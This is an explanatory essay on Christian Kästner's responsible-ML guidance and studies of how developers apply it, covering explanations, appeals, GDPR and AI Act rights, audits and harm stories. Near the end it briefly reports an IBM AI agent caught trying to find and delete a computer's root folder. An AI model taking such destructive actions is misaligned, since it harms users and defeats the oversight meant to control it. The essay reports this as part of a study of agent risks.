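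SHAP values for a single image would answer almost none of these questions. The developers would need to compare the tool with doctors, describe its training data and say which kind of mistake they had tried hardest to avoid. Other users want to know different things, and a team that guesses what they are is likely to be wrong. Kästner cites a 2023 study by Michal Luria in which people asked mostly about privacy rather than individual decisions.

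### Review and appeal

In November 2019 the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Two company representatives spoke to his wife, and one told her they were not discriminating: "It's just the algorithm." After his posts spread, the company raised her limit to match his. In a 2021 report, New York's Department of Financial Services found no unlawful discrimination. Even so, an applicant without a large following would have been unlikely to get the same correction.

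Kästner expects every model to make mistakes, so he advises companies to let people appeal to someone with the power to overrule the model. Companies often automate decisions because human judgment is slow and expensive, and he anticipates the objection that appeals would cost too much. He answers that human oversight may be part of the cost of doing business responsibly. If a company can't afford it, the product may not be viable in its planned form.

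The cost of human review depends heavily on how many decisions people review. Suppose a lender decides a million applications a year and each review takes half an hour. Reviewing all of them would take about 300 full-time employees, but reviewing only appeals would take three if one applicant in a hundred appealed. Kästner's position would be excessive for music recommendations, but it seems right for loans, because a lender that didn't hire those three people would save their salaries at the expense of the applicants it wrongly refused.

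Another objection is that companies often adopt models because people are biased and inconsistent, so human reviewers could bring back the problem. Kästner accepts this risk, but he cites sociologists who argue that bureaucracies depend on "street-level bureaucrats", local officials with some freedom to make exceptions, and that people would not accept a bureaucracy without them. A model can't make such exceptions when a case is unlike anything in its training data. The slides also suggest auditing the whole decision process instead of offering individual appeals. But a company can do both, and an audit alone would not help someone the company has already refused.

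### The legal right to an explanation

An applicant who doesn't know why a bank refused a loan has little to put in an appeal. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, whether or not they used a model. The slides cite Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas's criticism that these reasons tend to be generic. At most they let applicants check whether the bank had the right data about them, and they do little to expose discrimination.

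When Kästner finished the book, lawyers still disputed whether Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave people a right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice settled much of this dispute in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile-phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. The court suggested that the credit agency could meet this requirement by saying how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If an agency claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the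 customer may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that seriously affect a person, including those an employee makes based on the system's output. The organisation that used the system must provide the explanation, so a bank could not send its customer to the software vendor. But the EU has postponed the act's high-risk rules until December 2027, and applicants can hardly rely on Article 86 before then.

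Kästner feared that companies would meet such requirements with meaningless answers. The court's ruling makes that harder. But neither the ruling nor Article 86 requires the user study he recommends, and a company can still give an explanation that few customers understand.

### Who answers for the harm

Kästner rejects the Apple representative's excuse altogether. People chose the data, decided how accurate the model had to be, released the product and left out the safeguards. They should have assumed that any prediction might be wrong, so they can't blame the model for a wrong one.

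He applies the same reasoning to models and data from other companies. The firm that builds them into its product is typically responsible for the whole product, just as a carmaker is liable for a car delivered with defective tyres. It can seek contractual assurances from its suppliers, but it should expect to carry the full risk and must decide whether it can use a component responsibly. This gives the firm a reason to test what it buys. But software firms have mostly escaped liability through their licences, so the comparison with carmakers is a better guide to what they should do than to what the law will require. A firm that can use a model only through another company's servers also can't inspect it as thoroughly as a carmaker can inspect a tyre.

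Kästner thinks a supplier also has some responsibility, because it can choose its customers and licence terms. In 2020, several large technology companies stopped selling facial-recognition software to the police. The slides also discuss FaceSwap, a free program that puts one person's face on another's body in a video. Its developers wrote that it was not for unethical purposes and released it under a licence that disclaimed all liability.

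Developers disagreed about who was responsible. Kästner reports a 2018 survey by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, that drew more than 60,000 responses. Fifty-eight percent held upper management ultimately responsible for code that accomplishes something unethical, but 80 percent said developers had an obligation to consider the ethical implications of their code. Only 48 percent said the developers who create AI were responsible for considering its ramifications. The survey is now eight years old, but people who share a duty can still each leave it to the others.

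Kästner and Kang recommend written policies to prevent this. The chapter lists questions to settle before anything goes wrong, such as who makes sure the team has tested the system enough, who thinks through its side effects, and who decides which customers may buy it.

### Audits and the records they need

An audit is an in-depth examination of a model or system at one point in time. As Kästner explains in the Carnegie Mellon University chapter on fairness, auditors may calculate fairness measures, search the training data for proxies, and collect or generate new test cases. They may also recruit people from different backgrounds to look for problems the developers missed. Employees or hired outsiders can do this work.

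Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box*, an interview about a book on auditing AI, describes audits as typically done from outside the company, without its consent or cooperation. Outsiders often train a simple model to imitate the hidden one, then examine the imitation. This can mislead them because the imitation may rely on a person's sex even if the original does not.

The ICLR blog post *Fairness Audits as Theater* argues that a company that hires a reputable auditor gains legal protection and a claim to fairness, and then faces less pressure to change. The risk is greatest when the company chooses the questions and keeps the results to itself.

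Even a company willing to explain a decision may be unable to reconstruct how it was made. In chapter 24, Kästner describes a scenario based on the Apple Card dispute, in which a lender uses separate models to detect fraud, score the loan and make the decision. The lender often replaces these models and tests new versions on some customers, so two people who apply on the same day may be assessed by different versions. If the developers overwrite the old version each time, nobody can later establish which one was used to refuse a particular applicant.

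Kästner recommends recording the date, model, version, inputs and output of every prediction. Each version number should lead back to the training data, code and settings that produced the model. The team also has to keep a copy of the model, because retraining it on the same data may give a slightly different one. He advises testing in advance whether the team can trace a prediction back to that data, code and settings. A European lender now has a legal reason to do so, since it can't explain the procedure it actually applied to a customer if it no longer knows which model it used.

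## Tests of the approach, 2023 to 2026

Kästner's advice works only if ordinary developers do the work well when assigned it. Since 2023 his research group has tested whether they do, first with students and then with practitioners. Most of the tests concern explanations for users, which the group considered harder to regulate than privacy or fairness.

### Ten weeks of writing a policy

In the summer of 2023 the group tried to find out whether people who write rules and people who build models could agree on a policy for explanations. *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues, 2024) describes the ten-week project, which paired a sociology undergraduate who wrote the policy with a computer science undergraduate who had to comply with it. A professor and a doctoral student advised each of them.

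After a week of background reading, the students went through the same cycle seven times. He drafted a policy. She wrote explanations for models, such as those that predicted loan defaults or detected breast cancer in ultrasound images, and gathered evidence that the explanations complied with the policy. She often also tried to get around the policy by producing an obviously bad model or explanation that still met its wording. The whole team then discussed what had gone wrong, and he wrote the next draft.

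In one of these attempts, she trained a model on unbalanced data to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She explained that the model relied heavily on age for people over 50 and hardly at all for anyone younger. The sociologists could tell that something was wrong, and their questions helped reveal the bias. At that point, nobody on the team could say what a good explanation looked like.

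Putting such judgments into a rule was harder. An early draft required developers to state the "confidence" of each result, but the engineers didn't know whether this meant the model's own probability, its overall accuracy or something else. The sociology student tried "industry best practices" instead, but there was no agreed standard, so he dropped the subject. To stop companies from burying users in text, he limited explanations to three lines of 12-point type. The engineers couldn't fit enough information into three lines, so that rule was dropped too.

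The drafts improved once they specified who an explanation was for and what it should achieve, as Kästner also advises. In week six the team realised that a technically correct explanation could still confuse readers, so developers would have to test it on people. However, the week seven draft did not require such a test.

Nahar and colleagues never settled on a single policy, but they thought several of the later drafts were a solid basis for one. They concluded that beginners with expert guidance could write a meaningful policy in about two months, and they recommend collaborations of several weeks rather than the usual workshops and requests for comment. Their conclusion is fair for writing policies, but it may not extend to following them, because the computer science student met the policy's author twice a week and could ask him what he meant, while most developers only see the finished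 text.

### A handbook for nurses and a handout for patients

The group's next experiments gave finished policies to people who had no such access. *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors* (Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues, 2025) reported the first in March 2025, with 124 graduate students. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2025) added 70 students from the following semester, for a total of 194. Neither paper names the course, but Kästner's slides indicate that it was his. The students did the task as homework and decided after they had their grades whether to let the researchers analyse their work, and only 16 declined.

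The homework concerned an imaginary low-cost device that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. A model grades the damage from 0 to 4. Nurses or trained volunteers would use the device in mobile clinics and patients' homes. The students received a trained model and had to explain both the system in general, as in a handbook, and a single diagnosis, as in a printed handout. The researchers planned the task to take about eight hours.

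Beforehand, the students had 160 minutes of lectures, two readings and an 80-minute lab. These used the study of pathologists as an example of how users' needs differ, but mostly covered technical methods such as anchors. They did not cover the disease or how clinicians talk to patients.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned students six versions of the policy. The short text, one sentence from the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, required plain-language documentation of how the system works, who is responsible for it and how it reached its results. The long text added a list much like the sociology student's draft from week seven, including evidence of accuracy, the personal data used, the system's limitations, a way to report harm, and language at an eighth-grade reading level. Each text came with one of two stated purposes, preserving people's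 dignity or helping people work effectively with AI, or with no stated purpose. Students had to discuss how far they had complied, but their grades did not depend on it.

The wording of the policy made little difference. Only the long text listed limitations, personal data and ways to report harm, and students who received it were more likely to mention them, but compliance on these points stayed low. The stated purpose had almost no effect. Some students compared their policies with classmates', which may have reduced the differences. Students mostly wrote about what they already knew. Eighty-two percent reported the model's accuracy, whether or not their policy required it, and 2 percent wrote something the researchers considered clear to users without technical knowledge. Almost nobody named the organisation responsible for the device, although the first sentence of every version required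 it.

The students were also poor judges of their own work. Thirty-one offered evidence that their explanations were clear, and the researchers agreed with two of them. A company that lets its teams certify their own explanations may therefore learn little about whether those explanations are clear.

### What grading changed

Abba Omar and colleagues concluded that a policy needs either training or enforcement to work. The second experiment tried enforcement. All 70 students received the long list, and this time the graders marked them on compliance. The researchers also specified the readers in advance, with nurses and volunteers for the handbook and patients for the handout.

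Compliance rose on almost every requirement. The class and the assignment had changed along with the grading, so we can't be sure how much of the rise was due to enforcement. Compliance did not improve on naming the responsible organisation, which the researchers had stopped requiring. This supports their view that much of the rise was due to enforcement.

Even with grades at stake, only 20 percent of the students reported the personal data the model had used, and 47.1 percent gave a way to report harm. Some encouraged users to report problems without saying where. These students presumably wanted the marks, so many probably didn't understand the requirement or didn't know how to meet it.

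The explanations themselves remained bad. Across both experiments, the researchers judged that readers would need machine learning expertise to understand about 88 percent of the solutions. Students wrote about a "confusion matrix" (a table of a model's right and wrong answers) or highlighted parts of an eye photograph without saying what the highlighting meant. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Patients would also have needed medical knowledge to understand 22 percent of the explanations meant for them.

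With enforcement, students paid more attention to how people would use the device and what they should do with its results. To get marks for describing harms and precautions, students had to think about more than the model. The improvement was mainly in the handbooks. With enforcement, about 24 percent of the handbooks still focused too narrowly on the model, compared with 79 percent of the patients' handouts.

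A few students did write for their readers. One handout named the condition, said that it could lead to blindness and told the patient to see an eye specialist urgently. Its author had the same training as the other students, so the task was possible. But even the best handouts contained more than the clinicians the researchers consulted would have wanted. The clinicians' norm was closer to the result, the next step and a number to call.

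The researchers judged the explanations themselves, without patients or nurses, and they acknowledge that their knowledge of the field may have made them stricter than ordinary users. A patient would hardly have understood the list of SHAP values, but a user study, which the group had recommended in 2024, could have changed the figures for less extreme cases.

### Was it a fair test?

One weakness of the experiments is that the participants were students, though they were not complete beginners. Through internships, research or jobs, 63 percent had some experience in data science and 51 percent in software engineering. Nahar and colleagues regard them as typical of early-career developers, and perhaps better prepared than most, since they had just studied the subject. A team at a medical company, however, would know more about healthcare and could ask a clinician.

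The researchers also raise the objection that the experiment was "doomed to fail" because the students got little beyond a policy. Regulators of medical devices and aircraft software rely on experts, consultants and layers of organisational control as well as written rules, so the results reveal little about those industries. The results are more worrying for the many companies that publish AI principles with few details on how to apply them, and for everyday products, where Kästner wants responsible practices to spread but few teams have such experts.

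Nahar and colleagues suggest that teachers have students criticise and revise their explanations, write for different readers and compare the results. Students could interview patients or clinicians, or at least invent a representative user. Medical schools already hire people to play patients so that students can practise talking to them. Policymakers could recommend specific methods and say what evidence they would accept.

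The researchers propose software for working developers in which a language model criticises a draft explanation or plays a patient in a first interview. When they used language models to check their own coding of the students' work, they found the models unreliable for part of the task, so such a critic would need careful testing. The experiments did not test any of these remedies. The strongest argument for more training is that most students wrote for people like themselves even though the existing lectures had mentioned users' different needs.

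### Developers who see no problem

The students had to hand something in, but employees can often avoid the work, as members of the group saw in 2023 at a technology organisation that wanted to introduce responsible AI (RAI) in all its projects. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025), whose seven authors include Kästner, draws on about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions there. The organisation had templates, training and a governance team that coached developers. Yet a data scientist skipped the fairness section of a template, and another team completed its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately answered that the project had none.

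This raises a concern about Kästner's five deliverables, which also depend on documents and assigned tasks. One developer said she would use the templates only if her organisation required it, so a mandate would probably get more of them filled in, but the experiment with graded homework suggests that they might not be filled in well.

The developers had heard so much about biased courts and hiring tools that they thought of responsible AI as a problem for other people's products. The researchers therefore had a language model write "sticky stories" about harm from each developer's own product. The stories had to be concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant. In one, a maintenance program postpones repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift breaks down with a disabled employee inside.

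The researchers tested the stories on 29 practitioners. They advertised a study of model evaluation, without stressing responsible AI, to avoid attracting only enthusiasts. Each participant looked for possible harms in their own project, first without stories and then, for a different fairness goal, with two stories. Some received sticky stories, while the others received ordinary ones that the language model had written from a single simple instruction.

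| Average per participant | Ordinary stories: before | Ordinary stories: with | Sticky stories: before | Sticky stories: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 7.5 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm | – | 0.31 | – | 1.38 |

Participants with sticky stories spent twice as long on the second task as those with ordinary ones, and found more than four times as many new categories of harm. One of them, who worked on code generation, thought that societal harm had nothing to do with it and listed no harms in the first task. This participant called a sticky story "very implausible", but then admitted that a model could be biased towards English. The kind of story made no substantial difference for the five participants who were already committed to responsible AI.

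Everyone did the task without stories first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the second attempt. That doesn't explain the gap between the two groups, because both worked in the same order. Participants may also have spent extra minutes because they were confused, and thinking aloud in front of a researcher may have made them more diligent than they are at work. Two months later, nine people answered a follow-up survey. The six who had read sticky stories mostly described specific changes, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection. These results are at most encouraging, because the replies were few and self-reported.

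A longer list of harms is also not necessarily a better one. Nahar and colleagues counted and categorized the harms but did not measure how likely they were. Their software deliberately picks the most severe stories, and in a separate check, 89 percent of the sticky stories were relevant to the product, compared with 98 percent of the ordinary ones. A dramatic story can get a developer to start thinking about harm, but the team still has to work out which harms deserve its time.

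### What practitioners report

Research on industry gives a somewhat better picture of what companies now do. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners that appeared between 2019 and August 2025. Three of the nine researchers who wrote it also worked on the sticky stories, so the review is not entirely independent of Kästner's group, but it covers the work of many others.

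The reviewers found that awareness had grown and that companies were doing more of the work routinely. Studies from 2023 onwards describe regular fairness tests and specialised jobs. Some companies include documentation in employees' performance indicators, and the reviewers report that this kept people documenting even though the work is laborious. This partly supports Kästner's advice to make fairness a formal part of the job.

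More than 120 of the studies found that even people assigned to responsible AI often lacked the expertise or training for it, and more than 120 mentioned that companies gave it a lower priority than other AI development. Some practitioners deleted sex from the data and assumed that this removed the bias. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what they meant, much as the students had pasted in the output of their explanation software.

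Practitioners often told researchers that existing or expected regulation helped them persuade managers to fund this work. This complicates Kästner's advice not to wait for regulation, because a developer may agree with him and still need a law to get the budget. Most of the review's evidence consists of such accounts. Of the studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the tests by Kästner's group are valuable even though they rely on students and small samples.

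In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners about projects in 23 countries. Most participants understood that fairness mattered, but their teams handled it inconsistently, left gaps in the documentation and often put it behind accuracy, deadlines and missing features. Boufaied and colleagues cite as useless a requirement that a loan system treat applicants "fairly regardless of their financial background". A developer can't test that requirement, but following Kästner's advice to choose a measure of fairness first would at least produce something to test.

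Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers of AI agents, programs that use other software and take several steps towards a goal on their own. Kästner is not an author, though four of the six authors work at Carnegie Mellon. IBM had an AI ethics board and software for AI governance, and all 35 developers had already worked on the risks of their products. They still gave risks to the agent's performance, its adoption or the client's needs priority over users' privacy or the loss of jobs.

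Some of the risks close to the product were serious. IBM's security team caught one agent trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer. Developers responded with the kind of safeguards around the model that Kästner recommends, such as human oversight, access limits and data checks. These often worked by making the agent less autonomous, and so less useful. The developers also had no reliable way to assess whether the safeguards were effective, which makes them hard to defend to a manager who wants a more capable product.
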